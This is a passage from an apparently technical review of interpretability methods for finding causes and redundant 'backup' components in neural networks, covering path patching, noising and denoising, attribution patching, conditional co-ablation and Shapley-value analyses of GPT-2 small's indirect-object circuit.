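*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives a method that finds every minimal cause of a network's prediction under the 2015 definition. The method examines groups of settings at once by calculating upper and lower bounds on the network's output. If the prediction cannot change anywhere in a group, the method discards the group. If the prediction must change, the method has found a cause. Otherwise, it splits the group and repeats the test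 on each part.

In one example, a network classifies a loan applicant with negative cashflow and no unsecured exposure as high risk. Changing the cashflow alone does not change the classification, because under the model's equations the applicant then has unsecured exposure. If we also hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, the applicant becomes low risk, so the negative cashflow was a cause. A simple test would have missed it because another variable responded to the change, much as B responds to the removal of P.

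With a limit of 180 seconds per run, the method completed every test with up to 28 variables, which allow about 2.3 × 10^13 combinations. The median time at that size was 34.5 seconds. A third of the runs with 30 variables failed to finish, as did all of the runs with 34. Brute force worked only up to 20 variables. In 68.7% of the completed runs there was more than one minimal cause, so stopping at the first would often have given an incomplete explanation.

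These variables were yes-or-no facts about the input, such as whether the applicant had a high income. Strobel and colleagues did not look for causes among the network's internal components. With ten input variables, increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units hardly affected the running time, but this does not mean that the method could search 8,160 units for causes. Strobel and colleagues leave continuous variables to future work because these have no finite list of alternatives to search.

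Sampling takes less computation than an exhaustive search, but Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, finding a rare dependence by sampling can take as much computation as enumeration. An example would be a backup that matters only after three particular heads have been removed. Checking a suspected cause is much easier than searching for one, because a researcher who already suspects P and knows that B responds to it needs only one experiment.

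### From single answers to a capacity

Halpern distinguishes actual causation from general causal claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". His definitions might identify which heads caused GPT-2 small to answer "Mary" on one occasion, but an account of the mechanism for indirect object identification has to explain how the model handles such sentences in general.

A researcher could find the causes for each sentence separately and then combine the results, but the definitions do not specify how often a component must be a cause to belong to the mechanism. This matters because a head's role can vary with the input, as Rushing and Nanda found for the backup name movers. Averaging the heads' values first would not solve the problem, because the average may not match the actual value on any sentence.

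Combining the results would also include background conditions that are not components. On all these definitions, the worm's oxygen supply is an actual cause of its backing away, and a steady signal that a network's later layers need to work at all is an actual cause of its output. Mutual manipulability excludes such conditions because it also requires that the part respond to the input, which none of these definitions requires. The definitions can restore A1, A2 and P to the list of causes, but a researcher needs a further criterion to decide which causes are components.

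## Can path-specific effects separate a component's work from the compensation for it?

In the backup system, removing P affects the output by two routes. It takes away P's contribution, and it activates B, which replaces that contribution. An ordinary removal shows only the combined result, which is no change. A path-specific effect is the part of a causal effect that travels along chosen routes, so an experimenter can measure P's contribution by keeping the removal from reaching B. This works well for components that write directly to the output. It is less useful for finding dormant backups, and for studying early components, whose work and compensation pass through the same later layers.

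### Natural direct and indirect effects

Anyone who measures a direct effect has to decide where to hold the other variables. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the choice with a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. A patient might take aspirin only if treated, and the drug might help him only if he has taken aspirin. If we hold his aspirin intake at zero, the drug has no effect, but if we fix it at some dose, the drug works. Pearl calls the first result the natural direct effect, because the aspirin stays at the level the patient would have chosen without treatment, and the second a controlled direct effect.

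Holding variables constant cannot isolate an indirect effect, since the drug would still act directly. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as he would have taken with it. Let X change from a reference value x* to x, and let Z(x) be the value of the variable in between when X = x. Then

natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*);

natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*).

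To apply this to the backup system, leave the input on and let the change be the removal of P. B is 0 while P is present and 1 once P is gone, which gives four combinations:

| P | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The natural direct effect of removing P is −1 (second row minus first). The natural indirect effect is 0 (third row minus first), because B adds nothing while P is on. These sum to −1, but the total effect is 0. The missing +1 is an interaction, since turning B on changes the output only if P is absent. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, explain that one can report the interaction separately or add it to either effect. Here it makes sense to count it as indirect, because B raises the output from 0 to 1 when P is gone. The loss of P's work is then −1 and the compensation is +1.

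Contributions to a transformer's logits add up, apart from the final rescaling, so this interaction is usually small there. McGrath and colleagues' direct effect and compensatory response are nearly the same two quantities.

The overdetermination system has no compensation to separate. Removing A1 does not change A2, so the direct and indirect effects of removing A1 are both 0.

### Following single routes

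In the same paper, Pearl extended these definitions to any set of routes. The experimenter chooses which links to leave open, and every other link carries the value it would carry under the reference input. The path-specific effect is the total effect of changing the input in this altered system.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments can measure such effects. Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and both affect survival. One might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. The answer would separate the drug's effects from part of the medical response to them.

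No controlled experiment on patients can settle this in general. The same patient would need to have pneumonia for its direct effect on survival, but not have it for its effect on whether antibiotics are given. Avin and colleagues show that the same problem arises whenever a variable on an open route from the cause has both an open and a blocked route to the outcome. This variable is called a recanting witness. P is one, because we want to block its route to the output through B and leave its other route open.

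Pearl notes that measuring natural effects in people would require testing the same person both with and without treatment. Neural networks don't have this problem, because an experimenter can run the same network on two inputs, save every value and combine the values in a third run.

This is the basis of path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the name movers. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised it to any set of routes. They copy the shared parts of a network until each route from input to output has its own copy of the input. For the backup system, this gives

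output = x1 OR (x2 AND NOT x3),

where x1 reaches the output through P, x2 goes straight to B, and x3 reaches B through P. When all three copies are equal, the formula gives the same output as the original system. An experimenter can now change the input on one route at a time:

| Copies changed | Clean input, changed to 0 | Corrupted input, changed to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | output goes off | output comes on |
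| x1 and x3 | no change | output comes on |
| x2 | no change | output comes on |
| x2 and x3 | no change | no change |

Changing x1 alone on the clean input reveals P's contribution because it holds B at its actual value, which is the contingency that Halpern's 2015 definition allows. Changing x1 and x3 together is ordinary noising of P, which fails to reveal that contribution because B responds.

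One of these experiments also finds the dormant backup. If x2 alone changes from 0 to 1, B receives an "on" input while P is still off, so B comes on. Baumgartner and Casini recommend the same test. But the experimenter has to know that B receives the input by two routes and separate them. If she changes everything that B receives, as she would when treating B as a single component, B stays off.

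Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching to test hypotheses about which routes through a model matter. They send one input along the supposedly important routes and a different input along all the others, then measure how much the output changes. They tested induction, in which a model that has read "Nathan" and then sees another "N" predicts "athan". The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. In the usual explanation, one head records the previous token and later heads use this record. The routes named in the simplest version of this explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. After three rounds of revision, a longer list of routes accounted for 73.5%. One of the induction heads also seemed to repeat earlier words whether or not the context matched.

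A hypothesis can pass this test and still omit redundant parts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that if identical components decide an answer by majority vote, any set that contains a majority of them will reproduce the answer. In the backup system, the hypothesis that only P's route to the output matters passes perfectly whichever input is the clean one, even though it leaves out B.

### What noising and denoising measure

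Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the same theory to the routine experiments of noising and denoising. Let a be the clean input, a′ the corrupted one, and M(a) the value of component M on input a. Y(a, M(a′)) is then the output on the clean input with the component's value taken from the corrupted run. They define

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), which noising measures;

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), which denoising measures;

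INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the sum of the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the interaction (INT). The interaction is how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model receives the clean input instead of the corrupted one.

In both small systems, Y(a) is 1 and Y(a′) is 0. The other values are:

| Part | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′, M(a)) | NIE | PIE | INT |
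|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 or A2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The PIE recovers all three working parts but not the dormant backup, which neither noising nor denoising can detect.

The interaction is the same for A1 as for P, so it cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption. It can also be negative when two parts only add to a sum and the output levels off as that sum grows. In the earlier example, two parts each contribute 8 to a sum, and the output is the logistic function of that sum minus 4. If both contributions are 0 on the corrupted input, each part has an NIE of 0.018, a PIE of 0.964 and an INT of −0.946, although neither part responds to the other.

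Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the PIE is a path-specific effect, and describe the NIE as the same effect with an interaction mixed in. This contrast, and so the label "pure", depends on treating the corrupted input as the reference. If the clean input is the reference, noising also measures a path-specific effect (with the sign reversed), in which the rest of the model keeps its clean inputs. Pearl's definition of the natural indirect effect covers both cases, because either value can be the reference.

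The PIE also doesn't exclude compensation, because later components can still respond to the restored value. In McGrath and colleagues' toy model of erasure, a second component cancels whatever the first one adds. If the first adds nothing on the corrupted input, the second cancels the first's clean value when it is restored, so the NIE, PIE and INT are all 0. An experimenter can see the first component's contribution only by blocking the path through the second.

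The size of the interaction depends partly on the experimenter's choice of inputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

|INT| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in the rest) × (maximum curvature).

The two changes are the distances between the clean and corrupted values, and the curvature describes how sharply the later layers bend the relation between the residual stream and the output. Noising and denoising agree exactly if that relation is a straight line, and nearly agree if the two inputs are very similar. When the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996). On the indirect-object task with three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15.

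Interactions are also rare in one common type of benchmark. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from programs, because they know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component they patched. A method could therefore do well on these models and still have trouble with redundancy in a trained model.

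### The heads of GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each corrupted sentence used the same template as the clean one, but with new names, none of them repeated. The table gives the average effects on the logit difference, with each head's rank in brackets.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
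| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | −0.443 | 0.378 (10) |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 10.6 | Backup | 0.309 (5) | −0.132 | 0.177 (15) |
| 10.1 | Backup | 0.257 (6) | −0.146 | 0.110 (21) |
| 9.0 | Backup | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |

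The three name movers rank highest by PIE. By NIE, head 9.9 drops to twelfth, and head 9.6 is third from last because the model favoured the right name more when the experimenters removed that head's information. The four backups that behave like name movers also rank lower by NIE. Denoising can find these backups because they are partly active even when the name movers are intact. They already copy names, so their values differ between the two inputs.

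The negative name movers may cause part of the interaction. One of them, head 10.7, has to attend back to a name to suppress it. When name mover 9.9 is restored in a corrupted run, the sentence doesn't contain "Mary", so head 10.7 should suppress 9.9's contribution less than it does in the clean sentence.

Ranking by PIE misses other heads instead. Nine heads in the circuit, which are duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, detect that a name has occurred twice. All nine rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, head 5.5, ranks in the top 26 by PIE. Restoring the signal that "John" was repeated does little in a corrupted sentence that contains neither "John" nor "Mary", because the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. These heads resemble the parts of an AND, each of which has an NIE of 1, a PIE of 0 and an INT of 1.

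Noising can also miss such heads, depending on the corrupted sentence. If the experimenters had just swapped the two names, none of the four induction heads would have ranked in the top 26 by NIE. Using both noising and denoising with unrelated names would identify the name movers, the induction heads and the more active backups, but would require combining two different rankings.

### Interaction with what?

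A head's negative interaction does not identify the heads it interacts with. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed all three name movers and measured each backup's NIE again. If the backups took over from the name movers, the backups' NIEs should have grown. For three of the four backups that behave like name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), the NIE changed by less than 0.02. Only head 10.6's NIE grew noticeably, by 0.10.

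The largest changes were in heads that do not resemble name movers. Removing head 11.2 from the intact model improved the answer by 0.36, but once the name movers were gone, removing it made the answer worse by 0.24. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The separate effects of all eight backups add up to 0.45 in the intact model and 1.51 without the name movers, and these two heads account for about 80% of the increase. The combined contribution of the same eight heads also roughly tripled in Gong and colleagues' study of conditional co-ablation. So a group of backups can respond strongly even if the heads one would most expect to take over barely respond.

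Effects measured one head at a time can also be a poor guide to the effect of removing many. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but doing this to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The drop was also smaller with all 144 heads replaced in 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. Removing the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been removed. These heads had been pushing the damaged model towards the wrong name, whereas backups would push it towards the right one.

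### Cancellation in gradient estimates

Noising every component separately can take a lot of compute. Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, has 2.7 billion neuron values to test on a 1,024-token prompt. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates each component's effect by multiplying the difference between its corrupted and clean values by a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the component's value changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield estimates for every component.

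Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that attribution patching (AtP) can miss components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and later layers compensate with −0.90, so its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the compensation by a tenth, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the component looks a tenth as important as it is.

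Their improved method, AtP*, includes a step called GradDrop to prevent this. For each layer in turn, they set the gradient passing through it to zero, which is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value, and estimate every component's effect again. They then average the absolute values of each component's estimates. Because they drop every layer in turn, they don't need to know in advance which one compensates. In the example, if a single layer does all the compensating, dropping it gives an estimate of 1.00, which raises the average and makes the component hard to overlook.

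The researchers tested GradDrop on Pythia-12B with a prompt about which country a city is in. It greatly improved the rankings of the three most important neurons that the ordinary gradient had missed. Two of these had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons that had any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop made less difference when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation varied between prompts.

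But GradDrop only corrects errors in estimating the noising effect, which remains the measure of importance. Kramár and colleagues recommend checking the highest-ranked components by actually noising them. If compensation were exact, GradDrop would flag the primary component, but the check would then discard it because noising it would have no effect. GradDrop would not flag a dormant backup, because its clean and corrupted values are the same, so the gradient is multiplied by a difference of zero.

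### States that no input produces

Blocking a route usually puts a network into a state that no input could produce. To isolate P's work, the experimenter makes the output receive a 0 from P while B still receives a 1 from P. Steen and Vansteelandt say such quantities combine two incompatible states. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation without these combinations, so that future randomised trials could test its claims. The theory remains closely tied to Pearl's approach except where there is a recanting witness, which is the case that matters for backups.

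The objection is weak for a component's direct route to the logits, because only the final rescaling there can react to the unusual combination. It is stronger for longer routes, which pass through attention and MLP layers that may respond to the combination in ways they never would in normal use.

Using similar inputs reduces this risk. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it usually continued with another number. When they added random noise to the input of head 5.6, the probability of a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they instead used the head's values from a sentence with a different number, the probability was 88.0%. They suspect the head helps the model recognise that it has just read a number, and that random noise disrupts this recognition while using a different number preserves it. But they acknowledge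 that without knowing the true mechanism, nobody can say which method represents it better.

Studying an unnatural state can still help answer a practical question. Pearl imagines a manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. This question about disabling one route has an answer even if no patient has ever been in that condition. An engineer who plans to delete B has similar reason to ask what P contributes without it.

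### Which routes count as compensation?

Experimenters can measure direct effects without already understanding the mechanism, so critics who object that choosing the routes requires such understanding are wrong about direct effects. Wang and colleagues measured the name movers' direct effects by freezing every other head, and did not need to know that some of those heads were backups.

Freezing every later head doesn't work for components that act through other heads. The S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from "John", so freezing all later heads blocks this effect along with the compensation. The experimenter therefore has to choose which routes to leave open, and GPT-2 small has about 10^17 routes from input to output, even ignoring token positions. In each layer, a route can pass through any one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or past it.

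Suppose she leaves open only the routes she believes do the component's work. S-inhibition head 8.6 helps the name movers favour "Mary", but the negative name movers depend on it too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing head 8.6 roughly halved the harm that heads 10.7 and 11.10 did to the answer. If the experimenter considers this harm compensation, she will freeze the negative heads and probably find a larger effect for head 8.6 than if she considers it part of what head 8.6 does and lets them respond. Both measurements would be correct for the routes she chose, but she could not learn from either whether suppressing "Mary" is part of the head's work.

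## Can removing components together reveal what single removals miss?

In both small systems, removing the two parts together stops the output, although removing either one alone has no effect. Joint removal can therefore expose a dormant backup, which noising, denoising and measuring direct effects all miss. But the experimenter has to know which components to remove together.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2^144, or about 2.2 × 10^43, possible sets of heads to remove. A computer that tested a billion sets a second would need about 7 × 10^26 years to try them all. Testing only pairs would be easy, at 10,296 experiments, but pairs may not be enough, because if any one of three parts can produce the output by itself, removing two changes nothing. The name movers and their documented backups total eleven heads, and there are about 9 × 10^15 sets of that size.

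Researchers therefore use shortcuts. They remove components one after another without putting them back, start from a group they already know, or average over a sample of removals.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

What a search finds depends on how components combine. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. They built each gate in a tiny transformer with two attention heads, which gave these outputs:

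| Heads removed | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First head | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Second head | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from the top row and removes one head at a time. This changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates but not the OR gate. Denoising starts from the bottom row and restores one head at a time, which changes the output of the OR and ADDER gates but not the AND gate.

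Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND gate with an imaginary circuit that predicts "Prize" after "Nobel Peace". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron needs both words to predict "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, because the prediction fails if any one of them is missing. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already combines the two words.

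A greedy search can find a part that single removals miss, because it leaves earlier removals in place. In the overdetermination system, removing A1 changes nothing, so A1 stays out. Removing A2 then stops the output, so A2 goes back in. The search has tested a joint removal without trying every set, but it keeps only one of the two working parts, and the order of testing determines which. Under noising, methods that estimate all the effects from a single gradient find neither part, because they assess each one with the other still in place.

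Chen and colleagues recommend noising and denoising together, which adds little computation. Among circuits with equal numbers of connections in GPT-2 small, removing one found by both procedures damaged performance more than removing one found by noising alone, so the combined search had left fewer alternatives outside the circuit. The circuit found by both was no better at reproducing the intact model's output, and they acknowledge that this makes the advantage of the combined search hard to demonstrate.

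On the indirect-object task, their AND gates usually joined components with different functions. For example, induction heads needed input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. This only partly matches Wang and colleagues' circuit, in which the induction heads use the previous-token heads but the duplicate-token heads pass their signal to the S-inhibition heads instead.

They also claim that any circuit can be represented as a combination of the three gates. The backup system is a counterexample, because B comes on only if P is off, which requires a NOT, and none of the gates contains one. This is why even the combined search misses B.

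### Removing a known group first

Gong and colleagues avoid searching through sets by looking only for heads that become more important once a particular group is gone. In their method, conditional co-ablation, the experimenter supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers. She then ablates every other head u twice, once in the intact model and once with S already removed. If z stands for the model's logits, then

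δ(u) = z(nothing removed) − z(u removed);

δ(u | S) = z(S removed) − z(S and u removed);

score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)].

E measures how much the logits change. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gave it. Raising every logit by the same amount produces zero variance, so it counts as no change. The experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer to calculate E.

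In the backup system, let S be P and let E be the squared change in the output. Removing B changes the output by 0 while P is present and by 1 once P is gone, so B scores 1. An irrelevant part scores 0. But A2 also scores 1 if S is A1, so a score of 1 does not show whether a part is a dormant backup or was working all along. If the experimenter treated B as the primary and set S to B, P would score 1 and look like the backup.

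Gong and colleagues prove that information about single units in the intact model can be insufficient to find a perfectly dormant backup. They imagine a backup b and an irrelevant unit n, both with an activation of 1, which ablation sets to 0. Let q be 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is not, and let

output = q + (1 − q) × b.

When q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Units b and n then have the same activation (1), gradient (0) and ablation effect (0), so any score calculated from these three values alone is the same for both. When q is 0, the output equals b, so ablating b lowers it from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

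The proof does not cover information about relations between units. A researcher who knew the formula, or who compared the activity of different heads, might still find the backup without removing anything.

A second proof connects the method to interactions. The interaction between u and one primary component s is δ(u, s) − δ(u) − δ(s), where δ(u, s) is the effect of removing both. An interaction among three or more components is the part of their joint effect that remains after subtracting all the single effects and smaller interactions. Gong and colleagues show that

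δ(u | S) − δ(u) = sum of the interactions between u and every non-empty subset of S.

With three name movers there are seven such terms, and the method measures their sum without estimating any of them separately. This matters when any one of P1, P2 and B can produce the output. B's interactions with P1 and with P2 are each 0, but the interaction among all three is 1. A search through pairs would miss B, but removing P1 and P2 first reveals it.

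But opposite terms in the sum can cancel, and the score compares the sizes of effects while ignoring their directions. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, for example, removing head 11.2 improved the answer in the intact model but worsened it, by a smaller amount, when the name movers were also removed. A score based on size would fall, even though the head had begun to support the right answer.

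### The hand-off in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues checked whether their score ranked the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidate heads. The table gives the AUC for several rankings. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133, so a random ranking would average 0.5.

| Ranking of heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
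| AtP* with GradDrop, the best intact-state attribution method | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states accounts for most of the improvement, since AtP* also reached 0.938 when Gong and colleagues used it to compare the intact model with the one without name movers. The choice of primary set also matters. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers did. When they used these sets as the primaries, the AUC averaged only about 0.40.

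An AUC of 0.941 is less impressive than it sounds because only 8 of the 141 heads are backups. The eight highest-scoring heads included four of the backups. Correlated activity gave a nearly equal result, so some measurements of the intact model can also reveal these backups, probably because they aren't fully dormant.

Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by knocking out the name movers, so the comparison might favour any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore chose a second set of five heads without removing anything. These heads attended to the right name and copied names, but contributed little to the answer. Conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

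The three name movers had contributed 2.52 directly to the logit difference, yet removing them lowered it only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39, so the documented backups supplied only about half of the heads' compensation. Some of the rest probably came from the negative name movers subtracting less.

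Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in four equal steps instead of removing them in one. The backups' output rose from 1.00 times its normal size to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15. This even rise fits a constant link between the name movers and the backups better than a switch that turns the backups on, although an average over eight heads could hide thresholds in some of them.

To test whether the answer depended on the backups' response, they removed the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. Freezing the backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight highest-scoring heads instead lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. But a large drop doesn't show that the frozen heads are backups, since freezing eight heads chosen by AtP* lowered the logit difference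 by 1.36 and none was a documented backup.

Adding the highest-scoring heads also made the circuit respond more like the whole model when the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues define incompleteness as the gap between how far the logit difference falls in the circuit and how far it falls in the whole model after this removal. It was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.24 with the eight highest-scoring heads added. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal instead gave a lower value, 0.18, though only one of them was a documented backup. This test covers only the removal of the name movers, while Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion covers every possible removal.

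### Other mechanisms and models

The evidence is weaker outside this one circuit. Gong and colleagues removed four groups of heads, each on three kinds of prompt, then froze each remaining head to measure how much repair it provided. The score's rank correlation with this repair was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. It averaged 0.204 even when the name movers were the heads removed. The score can therefore rank a few backups near the top and still be a poor guide to how much repair each head provides.

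They also tested eight other models, of up to 8 billion parameters, on repeated sequences of random tokens. After removing each model's four strongest induction heads, they removed ten more heads. Removing the ten that conditional co-ablation selected caused more damage than removing ten random heads in every model. It caused more damage than removing the ten next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight. On average across the model families, AtP* did slightly better than conditional co-ablation. Nobody has documented backups in these models, so the test can't show whether the selected heads were backups or just important to the task.

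Conditional co-ablation also requires the experimenter to supply the primary set. Wrong inclusions in that set hurt performance more than omissions do. Supplying only one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94, while adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered it to 0.74.

Other methods can often identify the primary set. In the backup system, measuring direct effects identifies P, and testing the remaining parts with P removed identifies B. Finding a backup for B would take another round with both P and B removed. Measuring direct effects works less well if the primary component acts mainly through other heads, because its direct effect may be small. Denoising may find such a component, but only if the other inputs it needs are already present.

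### Averaging over removals

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, don't require a primary set. The calculation starts with every part removed and restores the parts one by one, recording how much the output rises each time. A part's Shapley value is the average rise when it is restored, taken over all possible orders.

In the overdetermination system, A1 and A2 can return in two orders. Whichever returns first raises the output by 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each has an average value of (1 + 0)/2 = ½. P and the dormant backup, B, also get ½ each, because either can produce the output when the other is missing.

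Keinan and colleagues applied Shapley values to multiple lesions in neuroscience, where the values can also represent regions that oppose each other. In the case Xu and colleagues cite, a frontal lesion reversed the neglect caused by an earlier parietal one. Suppose normal attention counts as 1 and neglect as 0, and that frontal damage alone has no effect. Restoring the parietal cortex adds 0 if the frontal region is damaged and 1 if it is intact, so its Shapley value is the average, ½. Restoring the frontal region adds −1 if the parietal cortex is damaged and 0 if it is intact, so its value is −½.

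Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Each filter responds to one kind of pattern anywhere in an image. They sampled random orders of removal, skipped the stages at which too few filters remained for the network to work, and concentrated the sampling on filters whose place in the top 100 was uncertain. Removing the ten highest-ranked filters lowered the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters had no effect.

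This is good evidence that the highest-ranked filters matter, but a low-ranked filter may still belong to an important group. If *k* parts can each produce an output alone, each has a value of 1/*k*. Suppose that 200 interchangeable filters together supply a tenth of a network's performance, and that 100 other filters supply 0.9% each. Each of the 200 then has a value of 0.05% and ranks below the top 100, although removing the whole group would reduce performance by a tenth.

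Averaging also hides when a part matters. P and B have the same value, even though B contributes only when P is missing. A part that helps in some combinations and does equal harm in others can have a value of zero.

### Separating redundancy from synergy

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, replace the average with three numbers. They measure a part's gain, which is how much restoring it reduces the model's error, for every combination of the other parts. Then

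uniqueness = smallest gain;

redundancy = gain when all other parts are missing − smallest gain;

synergy = largest gain − gain when all other parts are missing.

The three add up to the largest gain. The table compares them with Shapley values for systems of two parts, where the error is 1 minus the output. In the last row, each part adds ½ to the output.

| System | Gain if restored first | Gain if restored second | Shapley value | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
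|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values are all the same, but the three-part decomposition identifies each arrangement. The decomposition gives P and B the same numbers as A1 and A2 because it uses only the outputs, which are identical in the two systems.

Scores for the interaction between two parts can have a similar problem. Many are positive for synergy and negative for redundancy. *Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels* (2015) explains that such a score gives the difference between the two, so a system with equal amounts of both would seem to have neither.

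Testing pairs can also miss interactions among three or more components. Aghilar and colleagues consider a function of three inputs that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing any two inputs doesn't help predict the output, but all three together determine it. Some standard pairwise scores are zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of ¼ or −¼. The decomposition gives each input a synergy of ½ and no redundancy or uniqueness.

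Aghilar and colleagues report that their method separates redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. Name mover 9.6 had negative uniqueness, meaning that adding it to at least one combination of the other heads made the predictions worse. This agrees with Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that the model did better when they removed that head's information.

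Other definitions of redundancy are possible. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) uses a different decomposition and acknowledges that the concept remains ambiguous there. Aghilar and colleagues' definition depends heavily on the state in which all the other parts are missing, which may be far from anything the network does in normal use.

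The main practical limit is the number of combinations. Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 combinations of ten components, but they had to sample when they divided images into 196 patches. Sampling can make a part seem more unique than it is, because it may miss the combination in which another part takes over. A positive estimate of uniqueness therefore does not prove that the part has no backup, though a negative estimate is still reliable, apart from random error.

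## Does a dormant backup belong to the mechanism it would replace?

In the backup system, B does nothing while P works and takes over when P fails. The disagreement over whether B is part of the mechanism for the output is about what a description of a mechanism should explain. No further experiment could settle it, because we already know how the system behaves under every intervention.

Researchers could exclude a dormant backup, B, from the mechanism until it becomes active, or include it from the start. A third answer is relative: B belongs to the mechanism that keeps the output on when the primary component, P, fails, but not to the one that produces the output in the intact system. A fourth is that the intact and damaged systems have separate mechanisms for the same function. The relative answer is the most defensible, provided that researchers say which failure they have in mind.

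### The case for exclusion

While the primary component P is working, the input switches P on and P switches the output on. Including the backup B in this account would add a step that never happened. A simpler system with no B, in which the output equals P, would go through the same steps.

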